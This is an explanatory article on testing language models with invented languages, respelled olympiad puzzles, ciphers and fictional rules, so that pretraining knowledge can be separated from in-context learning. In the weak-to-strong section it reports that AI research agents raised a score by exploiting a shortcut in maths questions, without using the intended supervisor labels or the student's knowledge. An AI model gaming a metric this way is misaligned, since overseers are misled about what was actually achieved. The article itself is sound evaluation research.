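# Invented languages, ciphers and fictional rule systems for removing pretraining priors

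## Why test a model on a system it has never seen

Experimenters use invented languages, ciphers and fictional rule systems to test language models, the programs that write the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They make up a small language, scramble ordinary text with a key, or write the laws of a fictional country, and then give a model tasks within that system. The model cannot have read the answers, because nobody has written about the system before. The experimenters can still mark its replies, because the correct answers, called the ground truth, follow from rules they chose.

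Invented languages, ciphers and fictional rule systems are meant to remove an ambiguity in ordinary tests. Suppose a tenant asks a model to summarise a lease, and the summary picks out the deposit and the notice period. The model may have inferred what a tenant needs to know, or it may equally have reproduced the usual contents of lease summaries, which are common on the web. The summary would be the same either way. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, make the general point that plausible output does not show which process produced it.

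Unusual instructions partly distinguish the two explanations. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, contains 1,012 questions whose instructions go against habits that developers train into their models. Some ask for advice with no bullet points or paragraph breaks, others for code without comments or for a deliberately wrong answer to an easy question. Models followed these instructions markedly less well than the conventional ones in IFEval, the older test it is named after. On the English questions, the best of the 2025 models, OpenAI's o3, scored about 76%. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 40% in the version that answers directly and 54% in the version that reasons at length first. Habit is the likely cause, but the scores alone don't rule out that unusual instructions are simply harder to carry out.

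### What a model brings to a test

In pretraining, a developer trains a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an already trained model further, usually with a much smaller and more selective set of examples.

In-context learning means putting material in the prompt, such as a few worked examples or a whole grammar, for the model to use when answering. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the model's weights don't change, which is a main difference from pretraining and fine-tuning. The model therefore retains nothing from the prompt once it is removed.

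A model's pretraining prior is what it already expects about words, facts, rules or task formats because of its training text. Priors are usually useful, but they interfere with testing whether a model can work out something new, because a model with a strong enough prior can often give the right answer without working it out.

If a prompt contains a few film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a review with no label, almost any model will label the new review sensibly, because sorting reviews by sentiment is a common exercise in its training text. It will often do so even when the examples are wrong and a glowing review is labelled "negative". This is task retrieval, in which the model recognises a task from its training and applies what it learned there. If the labels are instead the digits 0 and 1, and the digit that stands for praise is chosen at random for each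 prompt, the model needs task learning. It has to get the rule from the examples because its training text can't show which digit stands for praise.

Both cases come from *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023), which used random labels and arbitrary symbols to separate the two abilities. It found that only the second grew with model size. The paper calls the first ability "task recognition", while *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) calls it "task retrieval".

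The line between the two is less clear than the example suggests. Fang and colleagues object that in the digit version the reviews are still readable English and the prompt still has its familiar format, so a model can retrieve the sentiment task and only has to learn which digit stands for which sentiment. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) go further, arguing that a model can handle made-up labels by finding the example most like the query and copying its label, a general skill it can learn in pretraining. To test this, they trained small models from scratch on artificial number problems. With enough variety in training, a model could handle labels it had never seen, provided the underlying formula was linear, like those it had trained on. It failed when the formula was quadratic, even if the prompt contained the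 right label.

Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, was also given tasks such as naming a word's opposite and spelling that opposite backwards. It tended to spell the original word backwards instead, which is the more common exercise.

Pan and colleagues had already conceded that what they called task learning might turn out to be an advanced form of recognition. There is some evidence that the two are different processes. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traced them to different attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, and found that the recognition heads lie deeper in the network. Experimenters can't guarantee that a task contains nothing familiar, but they can remove particular kinds of familiarity and see what the model can still do.

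### The weak-to-strong experiment

Much of the interest in using unfamiliar systems to test questions of intent goes back to an experiment at OpenAI. Developers steer their models largely by having people rate the output, which works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. A future model might write a million lines of code that no human can check. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied a version of this problem without waiting for such a model, by using a small model in place of the human.

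They fine-tuned a small model on ground truth for some task, which made it the weak supervisor, and had it label a fresh set of examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the strong student, on those faulty labels. For comparison they also fine-tuned the large model on ground truth, and took its score as the ceiling. Supervisors and students all came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

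PGR = (weak-to-strong accuracy − weak accuracy) ÷ (strong ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling.

The tasks fell into three families:

- **Language benchmarks.** These were 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all recast as two-way choices. Training GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. An extra training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even against the labels, raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student.
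- **Chess puzzles.** The student had to give the best first move. PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and could pass 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less.
- **Reward modelling.** The student had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, the judgement on which training by human ratings depends. PGR was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%.

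Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, which seems odd because they were trained to copy the supervisors' labels. Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the supervisor only has to bring out knowledge the student already has, rather than teach it something new. They hoped the student would learn the intended task without copying the supervisor's errors.

This is also where the experiment is weakest, as Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in the conference version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The students' pretraining text was full of human work and probably contained questions similar to those in the tests. The paper gives the example of simple science questions like those in SciQ, one of the benchmarks, and calls the problem pretraining leakage. The experiment aims to draw out what the student already knows, but the student's pretraining text included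 examples of the task done at human level. A superhuman model may have no examples of the superhuman part of its job, and that kind of knowledge could be much harder to draw out.

Some made-up numbers show how this inflates the PGR. Suppose the supervisor again scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%. A student that saw the task in pretraining may need the labels only to identify which task the supervisor means, and so reach 84%, a PGR of 0.8. This is very similar to task retrieval, with the labels as the cue. On a task that is just as learnable from correct labels but absent from the pretraining data, the student might reach only 66% with the same faulty labels, a PGR of 0.2. An experimenter can't tell from the PGR alone which case applies.

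It is hard to say how much leakage inflated the 2023 results. PGR was highest on public benchmarks and lowest on OpenAI's private preference data, which is consistent with leakage, but Burns and colleagues left the cause of the difference open. They suspected that leakage helps a model more when it learns from a prompt than by fine-tuning.

Burns and colleagues also ran one check with no leakage, using images. They used labels from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to train a simple classifier on the internal representations of DINO models, which learn from images without labels. They report a PGR of roughly 40% to 60%, so the effect does not depend entirely on leakage. But classifying images is very different from carrying out an instruction as its author meant it, and the question stayed open for language. Pretraining remains central in later theory. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in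 Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the essential prerequisite for the effect, and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) models the process as the elicitation of pretrained knowledge.

High PGRs have since become easier to get. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents work on the problem using two small open models. On a chat-preference task, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, while two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods. One of the agents' best methods gave no gain beyond noise when the team tried it on a production-scale Claude model. On the mathematics questions, the agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often the right one, so they could get a high PGR without using the supervisor's labels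 or the student's knowledge. Such shortcuts would be easier to find and remove in a task where the experimenter had put in every regularity on purpose.

### Layers of prior

"Never seen" can mean several things, because a model's prior has several parts and an invented system rarely removes all of them. A model has expectations about which strings of letters occur as words, what words mean, and how grammar joins them. It also has expectations about facts, the rules of practices such as contract law or chess, and task format, such as what sort of answer usually follows a given sort of question. The table shows which of these expectations each family of invented systems removes.

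| Layer | Invented language | Cipher | Fictional rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms | Yes, if the words are new | Yes with a letter cipher; a word cipher reuses familiar words | No |
| Word meanings | Yes, though the ideas behind the words usually stay | Hidden until the model decodes the text | Only for terms the rules redefine |
| Grammar | Only if the designer departs from familiar grammar | Mostly no, since word order survives | No |
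| Facts about the world | No, unless the texts describe an invented world | Hidden until the model decodes the text | Yes, if people, places and events are invented |
| Rules of a practice | No | No | Yes |
| Format of the task | No | Partly, if the cipher covers the instruction too | No |

A word cipher is a good example of removing one layer while keeping those next to it, because it changes what some words mean but leaves punctuation and word order intact. In the scheme of Fang and colleagues, every "school" in a text might become "apple". Each word on the page is still an ordinary English word, but some no longer have their usual meaning.

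Grammar is the part of a test language that designers are most likely to underrate, because a made-up vocabulary laid over English grammar hides much less than it appears to. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most of the content words in English passages with nonsense, keeping the word order, the small function words and endings such as "-ed". Given a whole paragraph of the altered text, a model rendered "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair"; the original had "a second chair". The researchers then replaced every content word in a passage about American law with BLANK. Google's Gemini 3 Pro still recovered the subject, federal law overriding state law, and most of the argument, but it gave the example as warnings on cigarette packets when the original had labels on hearing aids. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas take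 slips like this as a sign that the model reconstructs such passages rather than reciting them. This slip also shows the influence of pretraining, since cigarette warnings are the more familiar case.

The usual way to keep a model from relying on remembered facts is to rename the people and places involved. *SynthWorlds* (2025) builds two parallel collections of documents and tasks, one about real people and places and one about invented counterparts, and compares a model's performance on the two. Stored knowledge can help only with the real collection, so the comparison shows how much that knowledge contributes.

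Fictional rules are most useful when they make a model's prior wrong, whereas renaming only makes it useless. For example, if a fictional contract law counts silence as acceptance, a model that falls back on ordinary contract law will give a particular wrong answer that the experimenter can predict and count, while a model that is merely confused will make varied errors. *Absurd World* (2026) uses small, fully specified tasks of this kind and finds failures that arise specifically when the stated rules contradict what a model has learned to expect of the domain. Zimmerman and colleagues apply the same idea to language. They describe fictional languages with rare or unattested combinations of features and give no sample sentences, so that following the instructions conflicts with the patterns of ordinary text.

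Tests built on invented systems usually keep a familiar task format. Translating a sentence out of an invented language is still a translation exercise, and applying a fictional statute to a set of facts is still a law exam question. Pretraining data contains many examples of both. An experimenter may be content to keep the format familiar, since a model that does not know what kind of answer to give will fail for reasons unrelated to the invented rules.

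## Inventing a language or disguising a real one

An experimenter who needs a language that a model doesn't know can borrow a constructed language, or conlang, that already has speakers, make up a new one, find a natural language that few people write, or respell a real language so that its words are no longer recognisable. These options differ in how much effort they take and how much of the pretraining prior they leave in place.

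### Where an unfamiliar language can come from

Klingon, which Marc Okrand devised for the *Star Trek* films, and Toki Pona, which Sonja Lang built from little more than a hundred words, are easy to use in experiments because both have dictionaries, grammars and fluent speakers who can check a test. But both also have a good deal of text online, which is probably in a model's pretraining data, so they are poor tools for removing priors. Klingon normally puts the object first and the subject last, which is very rare among natural languages, but a model may have learned this fact about Klingon in pretraining. Toki Pona is also a posteriori, meaning that Lang adapted its words from natural languages instead of making them from scratch, as the creator of an a priori conlang would.

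The UK Linguistics Olympiad, a puzzle contest for school students, has set problems in Esperanto, Afrihili, Arcutan and other invented languages, according to *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (2026). This works because few of the students know the languages, but a model trained on the web is much more likely to have encountered them in training.

A conlang made for one experiment has no such history, but it takes a lot of work to create. *ConlangCrafter* (Alper, Yanuka and colleagues, 2025) points out that hobbyists may spend years or decades on a full language. Even small test sets take expert time. For *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (Taguchi and Sproat, 2025), a trained linguist wrote 405 reference answers, covering 45 English sentences in each of nine invented grammars.

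An invented language keeps whatever features of the designer's own language they didn't think to change. For an English speaker, these often include tenses, plurals and one word for each English word. Making the language less like English may also make it harder. *UNVEILING* (2025) found that models scored lower on olympiad puzzles when the words contained more grammatical parts. A low score on a heavily inflected invented language could therefore come from its difficulty or its unfamiliarity.

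Rare natural languages differ from English in ways that a designer might never consider. Languages group relatives and colours differently, for example, and the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad had a problem on kinship terms in Sakurabiat, a language of Brazil, and one on colour words in Yélî Dnye, from Papua New Guinea. To use a rare language, an experimenter needs a good description of it or a willing speaker. Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers, became a standard choice largely because a linguist had published its grammar.

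Models can know something about a language even when little text in it is available online. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues gave nine large models multiple-choice questions about the five languages in the 2026 contest. Guessing would score 25%, but the models got 73% to 94% on background facts and 38% to 75% when they had to pick out real words of the language. Web collections held less than a megabyte of text in each language, but all five had English Wikipedia articles, some with notes on grammar. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025), which uses a puzzle in Chickasaw, argues that factual recall can't solve such problems because the languages are rare or absent in training text, and these results suggest that claim is too strong.

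| Source | Main cost | What a model may still know |
|---|---|---|
| Conlang with a community | Very little | Its words, grammar and texts |
| Conlang made for one experiment | Designing it and working out reference answers | Sentence structures and concepts carried over from known languages |
| Rare natural language | Finding a reliable description or a speaker | Some facts and words, and the grammar of related languages |
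| Real language in disguise | Expert respelling rules for each puzzle | The language's grammar and concepts, and perhaps its alphabet |

### Respelling a language without breaking it

The most thorough use of disguise is *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from 82 UK Linguistics Olympiad problems. A typical problem gives some words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver has to infer the rules and translate new examples, which takes no outside knowledge. The problems contain 1,005 sub-questions. Khouja and colleagues created up to six respelled versions of each problem, which brought the total to 6,995 sub-questions, including the originals. They also replaced the language's name with "Language X" and removed geographical and cultural clues that a solver doesn't need.

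They respelled each language by exchanging its letters among themselves, treating combinations such as "sh" as single units. The exchange can't be random, because many puzzles depend on how the letters sound. Turkish is a good example. It has a suffix meaning "lacking", like the English "-less", and the vowel in the suffix depends on the last vowel of the word before it:

| Last vowel | Lips | Tongue | Suffix |
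|---|---|---|---|
| e or i | Spread | Front | -siz |
| ö or ü | Rounded | Front | -süz |
| a or ı | Spread | Back | -sız |
| o or u | Rounded | Back | -suz |

This is vowel harmony, in which the position of the lips and tongue carries over from the word into the suffix. So *para* (money) gives *parasız* (cashless), and *son* (end) gives *sonsuz* (endless). A student can use the puzzle's pronunciation notes to find one rule behind all four forms.

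Suppose someone swaps the vowels at random, so that a becomes e, ı becomes u, o becomes ö and u becomes i. This turns *parasız* into *peresuz* and *sonsuz* into *sönsiz*. The suffix now has a rounded back vowel after a spread front one in the first word, and a spread vowel after a rounded one in the second, so its vowel no longer matches the sound of the one before it. A solver could still list which vowel follows which, but could not work out the suffix after a vowel missing from the examples. The puzzle has become harder and possibly unsolvable, so a low score on it would be uninformative.

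Khouja and colleagues therefore replace the vowels in pairs. In a respelled sample on Inspect Evals' *LingOly* page, "cashless" is *semepib* and "endless" is *pölpüb*. The pair a/ı becomes e/i, and o/u becomes ö/ü. The suffix still takes its vowel from the same pair as the vowel before it, so the reasoning is the same as in real Turkish. Keeping each pair together and in order allows 4! = 24 of the 8! = 40,320 possible arrangements of the eight vowels.

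Each problem needed its own rules for swapping letters, which Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) set out in the appendices to the preprint of *LingOly-TOO*. If a puzzle depends on the match between p, t, k and their voiced partners b, d, g, each pair must stay together, which gives 3! = 6 arrangements. If it depends only on whether a consonant is voiced, the two groups can be shuffled separately, which gives 3! × 3! = 36. In the Somali problem, t, d, dh and sh stay fixed because they change into one another in the course of the solution and no other consonants could replace them.

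Some whole words also stay fixed. Many students began solving a puzzle on Taa, a language of southern Africa, by guessing that *bòkòsè* meant "box", and respelling the word would have removed that clue. Names of people, deities and sacred places also keep their spelling. One person annotated all the problems and two colleagues with olympiad experience checked them. Two medallists from the international contest then audited a sample and agreed that the same steps still solved the problems.

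Respelling the words this carefully keeps the puzzle intact, but it hides vocabulary much better than grammar. The respelled Turkish still uses the Turkish alphabet, including ş and the dotless ı, and still has vowel harmony, which linguistics textbooks often illustrate with Turkish. A model could plausibly guess the language and recall the harmony rule, even though it can't recall any of the words.

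### Scores before and after the disguise

Khouja and colleagues tested fifteen model variants, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025. They scored by exact match, giving credit only for answers identical to the reference. Partial credit would have been misleading. For example, one question requires translating "your iguana", with a plural "your", into Ulwa. The puzzle includes the word for iguana, *kahma*, and the correct answer is *kahmanama*. Claude Opus 4.1 answered *kahmana*, which is spelled nearly the same but has the wrong possessive in the wrong place.

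The best score fell from about 0.59 on the original problems to 0.48, achieved by GPT-5, on the respelled ones. GPT-5 scored 0.81 on the easiest of the five difficulty levels and about 0.31 on the hardest. Reasoning at length before answering raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on respelled problems from 0.30 to 0.44.

Khouja and colleagues also calculated a worst-case score, which counts only the lowest-scoring version of each question. GPT-5 scored 0.29, which they read as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. But if a model's answers vary by chance, its lowest score over several attempts will fall below its average. Part of the drop from 0.48 to 0.29 would probably appear even if the model attempted the same version of each question six times.

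The loss varied widely between languages. Respelling lowered scores by about 0.59 on the Japanese and Finnish problems and 0.57 on the Italian one, while some respellings of Navajo and of Tadaksahak, spoken in Mali, raised them. On the two hardest levels, the loss grew with the language's number of speakers, a rough proxy for how much text in that language a model was trained on. The relation was weaker on easier problems, possibly because models fall back on their knowledge of a language only when they can't solve the puzzle without it.

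### Is lost knowledge the cause?

A model may score lower after respelling because it can no longer use its knowledge, or just because the new text is harder to read. Khouja and colleagues ran four checks to separate these explanations.

The most direct was a no-context control, which means asking the questions with the teaching material removed, so that nobody could answer by reasoning. GPT-4o still got 8% right in the original spelling and 2% after respelling. Llama 3.3 70B got 5% and 3%. Among GPT-4o's correct answers was a Welsh translation of "A doctor went to Wales", which it had produced simply by knowing Welsh. (*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) applies a finer version of this control to olympiad puzzles by deleting individual examples.)

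The control shows that respelling blocks direct recall, but direct recall explains only part of the drop in scores. Given the full puzzle, GPT-4o scored 0.314 on the originals and 0.156 on the respelled versions, according to the leaderboard figures that Inspect Evals reproduces. Answers available without any context account for perhaps 0.06 of that loss of about 0.16. The rest may come partly from losing knowledge that helps only in combination with the examples, such as where a familiar word is likely to end, and partly from the strangeness of the respelled text.

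One kind of strangeness is peculiar to language models. They read text in tokens, chunks of letters that a program called a tokeniser cuts according to how often they occur. A common Turkish ending might be one token, whereas its respelled form might break into several arbitrary pieces. To test this, Khouja and colleagues took Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model from Cohere, and forced it to read the puzzle language letter by letter, or with a dash between letters:

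| Spelling | Usual tokens | Dashes between letters | Single letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.053 |
| Respelled | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.035 |

Neither change helped with the respelled problems, so Khouja and colleagues conclude that tokens alone don't explain the loss. But the gap between original and respelled text is 0.037 with the usual tokens and only 0.006 with dashes, mainly because scores on the originals fell. Some of the advantage of real spelling may therefore come from familiar tokens. That familiarity also comes from pretraining, but it is different from knowing what the words mean. Aya's scores were very low throughout, and it gave more unusable answers under the altered tokens, so the experiment is weak evidence about stronger models.

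Models might also have seen the olympiad's public answer sheets, so Khouja and colleagues obtained five problems from the 2025 contest before they went online. When the languages in these problems were disguised, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.25 to 0.15, GPT-4o from 0.16 to 0.09, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning from 0.25 to 0.20, and o3-mini from 0.10 to 0.08. Five problems are very few, but the drops can't come from memorised answers.

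As a last check, Khouja and colleagues gave each of 172 monolingual English speakers with university degrees one of six easy problems, in either its original or a respelled form, and up to 45 minutes to solve it. The average score was 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the respelled versions. This difference of 5.7 percentage points is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.041 on one test and 0.059 on another.

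Nobody in the trial had learned the languages beforehand, so most of that loss presumably comes from the odd look of the text. People in the respelled group also seem to have given up sooner. But the respelling may also have deprived English speakers of a little useful knowledge. The Umbrian problem included the Latin words *populum* and *urbs*, which someone who knows "population" and "urban" can partly guess.

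On these six problems, models on average lost more than people (8.6 points according to the paper's main text, 12.8 according to an appendix). Reasoning models, which work at length before they answer, lost only about as much as people did, so the trial gives little reason to think that anything beyond unfamiliar spelling lowered their scores.

That finding doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The six problems were easy, and Khouja and colleagues had chosen languages that Google Translate couldn't help with, so there was little stored knowledge for the disguise to remove. The largest losses came from languages like Japanese and Italian, which the trial left out. People's scores were also so close to the 9% expected from guessing that they had little room to fall. A trial on the Italian problem, with solvers who know no Romance language, would better show how much of the large losses is due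 to knowledge.

### What newer models can do

The published *LingOly-TOO* results end with models from 2025, and 0.48 is almost certainly no longer the highest score. The best evidence for 2026 comes from Sánchez and colleagues, who gave models the five individual problems from that year's International Linguistics Olympiad before the problems were published. Jury members marked a selection of the answers by the same rules they used for the students. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the 70.0 needed for a gold medal, and would have come fourth among 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver.

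These problems kept their original spelling, so they don't show how much respelling would lower scores. Sánchez and colleagues tried a milder disguise, removing the language names and background notes. On the automatic score, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 60.1 to 57.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 55.8 to 50.2, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 39.4 to 46.8. None of the seven models changed by a statistically significant amount. Averaged over the models, scores fell clearly only on Yélî Dnye, by 5.8 points. That language's name is a clue, because *dnye* means "language" and one question depends on that word.

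Sánchez and colleagues conclude that knowing about the languages helps models little in solving the problems. That seems likely for languages this obscure, but the test was small. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.8 runs from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 10, which does not rule out a loss as large as the one in *LingOly-TOO*. The model could also still see the real words.

The jury's comments also indicate that a model can get many answers right without having settled on a single grammar, so high scores should be interpreted with caution. Human contestants tended to find one compact account of the language, whereas models often explained each question separately and sometimes contradicted themselves. In most of the Yélî Dnye questions, Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly derived the names of objects from colour words, but when asked directly in a later question how the colour words are formed,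 it gave the correct account.

### Languages written by language models

Designing a conlang takes a long time, and the program *ConlangCrafter* has a language model do it. It prompts the model to write the sound system, then the grammar, then a vocabulary, and finally to translate sentences into the new language. Before the sound and grammar stages, the model lists ten features with five options each, and a random number generator picks among the options. The model then criticises and corrects its own work.

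The random choices help counter a model's tendency to invent languages that resemble one another more than real ones do. Alper and colleagues compared languages on 16 basic features, such as word order and the use of tone, and measured diversity as the average share of features on which two languages differ. That share was 0.43 for 1,874 natural languages, but only 0.25 to 0.35 when a model wrote each language from a single prompt. The full program raised it to between 0.56 and 0.60. Most of the gain came from splitting the work into stages, and a smaller part came from the random choices.

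The languages are also fairly unlike any single existing one. For those that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, the closest natural language shared on average 56.4% of the features that could be compared, and never more than 69%. The combinations are new, but most of the individual features are not, because the model compiles the list of options from its training data about the world's languages.

A more serious drawback for testing is that the translations often break the invented language's own rules. At best, 54% were fully consistent with the grammar that the model had written. The judge was another model, OpenAI's o3, which was somewhat stricter than the linguists who checked its work. Even so, an experimenter would have to correct such translations before using them as ground truth. Two doctoral students in linguistics needed about 35 hours to check 20 languages and 200 translations.

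The influence of English is easier to see in Taguchi and Sproat's procedure. A model starts from an English sentence and changes one feature at a time, for instance the word order first and the case endings later. The output is a gloss, a line of English word stems with grammatical labels attached, and a separate program supplies the invented words. Taguchi and Sproat acknowledge that bits of English often survive, such as the "do" of "do you know" and the "be" of passive sentences.

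One test sentence is "The children played in the park". In the invented grammar, a prefix on "park" marks location, so the correct gloss has no word for "in". All six models left an "in" after "park", even when given a summary of the grammar and four worked examples. A test language built from that output would accidentally contain an English preposition.

The same experiments show what kinds of grammar models expect. The models made more errors with rare word orders, although the correlation was weak. In principle, rearranging an English sentence into the order object, verb, subject is no harder than rearranging it into subject, object, verb. Three of the models placed every word stem correctly in the Arabic-like and Welsh-like grammars, which put the verb first and the subject second. The average error score was 85 on a grammar designed to combine unusual features, compared with 28 on the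 Welsh-like one.

When a model invents a language, the words can be new to it, particularly if a separate program generates them, but the grammar is a new combination of familiar parts. If the description leaves something open, such as where an adverb goes, the model will probably fill the gap the same way when it takes the test as it did when it wrote the language, and this habit will be scored as learning. Neither Alper and colleagues nor Taguchi and Sproat tested for this. An experimenter could reduce the risk by testing models from a different developer, though these will have been trained on much of the same text. It would be safer to let the model suggest features and then write the chosen rules as a program that produces every reference answer, because someone has to settle details like adverb placement before the program can run.

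## Enciphering the inputs or the instructions

A cipher disguises text by a fixed rule, so a program can apply it to any existing test and the old answer key still works. This takes much less work than constructing a language. The respelled olympiad problems were letter ciphers too, though each needed its own rules to stay solvable. How much a cipher hides depends on what it replaces and which part of the prompt it covers.

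### What each kind of cipher hides

A letter cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. A word cipher does the same with whole words or tokens. Experimenters can also leave the text alone and swap the labels, so that a bad review counts as "positive". The table shows these changes applied to a simple request.

| Change | What the model sees | What stays readable |
|---|---|---|
| None | Is this review positive or negative? The cream ruined my skin. | Everything |
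| Letter cipher on the review | Is this review positive or negative? Uif dsfbn svjofe nz tljo. | The question, and the length of each word |
| Word cipher on the review | Is this review positive or negative? The window borrowed my Tuesday. | The question, the small words and the grammar |
| Swapped labels | The original text, after examples that call bad reviews "positive" | Everything except the meaning of the labels |
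| Letter cipher on the question | Jt uijt sfwjfx qptjujwf ps ofhbujwf? The cream ruined my skin. | The review |

The changes differ in how much a solver has to work out. Two labels can pair with two meanings in only two ways, so the key is one bit, and one correct example supplies it. The 26 letters can be rearranged in 26! ways, about 4 × 10²⁶, so the key is about 88 bits. For a word cipher on a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the key is about 118,000 bits, far more than any ordinary prompt could reveal. In a letter cipher, decoding one word also helps the solver decode other words that share its letters. In a word cipher, knowing that "window" means "cream" helps very little with "borrowed".

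When the cipher covers only the data, the model still gets its task in plain language. *RASHID* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) applied letter ciphers to text in ten languages, including Spanish, Turkish and Hindi, and asked models to translate it. Spanish became "Serra", in which *Esta es una frase de ejemplo* ("This is an example sentence") reads *Okjí ok áfí plíko yo osoñztó*. The instruction stayed in English, and the fullest prompts also described Serra as a newly discovered Romance language. The cipher hid the vocabulary, but the model could still use what it had learned about translation and Romance grammar.

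Enciphering the instruction hides the request only until the model decodes it, which models can often do quickly. Invent with Python (2026), a programming website, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a message in rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The message asked whether the model understood and told it to call the writer Christopher if it did. Gemini recognised the cipher, decoded the message and used the name. Once a model has decoded an instruction, its usual expectations about such requests apply, so an enciphered instruction tests decoding much more than interpretation. If the data stay in English, the model may not need to decode the instruction at all, since an unreadable question next to a product review is quite likely to be about sentiment.

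### Why knowledge of English breaks a letter cipher

In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed how to estimate the amount of enciphered text that determines the key. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits of information. In real English a letter carries only about 1.5 bits, because the letters around it make it partly predictable. The difference of 3.2 bits per letter is the redundancy of English. It lets a solver reject wrong keys, since a wrong key nearly always turns the ciphertext into gibberish. The key has 88.4 bits, so the text needed is:

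88.4 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

With *n* letters of ciphertext, roughly 2^(88.4 − 3.2*n*) keys should give readable English. That is about 10¹⁷ keys for 10 letters, 22 million for 20 and less than one for 28. Many of these keys differ only in letters that the passage doesn't contain, so there are fewer different readings than keys. "The cream ruined my skin" has 20 letters, and another word or two would bring it to 28.

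All of this depends on the solver knowing English. Solvers start from facts such as E and T being the most common letters and TH the most common pair. If the hidden message were random letters, it would have no redundancy, and every key would give an equally plausible result no matter how much ciphertext the solver had. A letter cipher on English text therefore doesn't remove a model's pretraining prior, because the model uses that prior to break the cipher. Once it succeeds, it can again use everything it knows about English.

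Shannon's figure assumes unlimited time to try keys, and a model answering a prompt may not manage the search. Bafna and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 150 passages in five of their languages. They asked it to guess the language, work out the type of cipher, decipher the passage and translate it. For Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French, it usually guessed that the hidden language was English. Its deciphered text had almost nothing in common with the originals. With word lists and examples to help, its translations scored 36 on chrF, a scale from 0 to 100 based on overlapping characters. It scored 42 when it had the same help but didn't try to decipher, and 61 when it translated the original languages. Without the word lists and examples, it scored 23, slightly below the 26 it got for guessing at unreadable text.

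Bafna and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1 almost certainly wasn't secretly deciphering the text. That seems right for this model and these prompts, but they acknowledge that a model with suitable training, more text or better instructions might succeed. Their cipher is also easier to break than a fully random one because they shuffled vowels and consonants separately to keep the words looking natural. For English, this would cut the key to about 72 bits and the text needed to break the cipher to about 23 letters.

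### A reversible cipher and an irreversible control

Even when a model can't break a cipher outright, its score on enciphered text is hard to interpret, because it may have learned part of the cipher from the examples or relied on whatever the cipher left readable. *ICL CIPHERS*, by Fang and colleagues, separates these two explanations by comparing a model's scores on a word cipher it could learn and on a scramble that is impossible to learn.

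Let *V* be the model's vocabulary of tokens. A cipher is a function *c* that assigns to each token in *V* a token in *V*, possibly the same one. The tokens that change form the set *S*, and the shuffle rate *r* is the share of the vocabulary that *S* makes up. In the reversible version, *c* is a bijection, meaning that no two tokens share a replacement, so an inverse *c*⁻¹ exists. Suppose *h* is the rule that takes an ordinary review *x* to its correct label, and *x*′ is the enciphered review. Then:

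*h*(*c*⁻¹(*x*′)) = *h*(*x*)

The enciphered review therefore still determines the right label, and a model could in principle learn the combined rule from examples. In the irreversible version, every appearance of a token in *S* gets a new random replacement from *S*. "School" might become "apple" in one line and "river" in the next, so there is no cipher to learn. Both versions replace the same tokens. Fang and colleagues use the difference in accuracy between them to measure task learning, as opposed to task retrieval.

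Several choices make the comparison fairer. Models handle frequent words better than rare ones, so Fang and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into ten groups by frequency in Wikipedia and swapped tokens only within a group. They left punctuation and special markers alone, and didn't swap tokens that begin with a space with those that don't. They also chose examples for each test item to show the model tokens that had been changed in that item. If the item had fewer changed tokens than the prompt had examples, each of those tokens appeared in at least one example, and the remaining examples were random. If it had more, they picked one token for each example to contain. Choosing all the examples at random gave similar trends but less stable scores.

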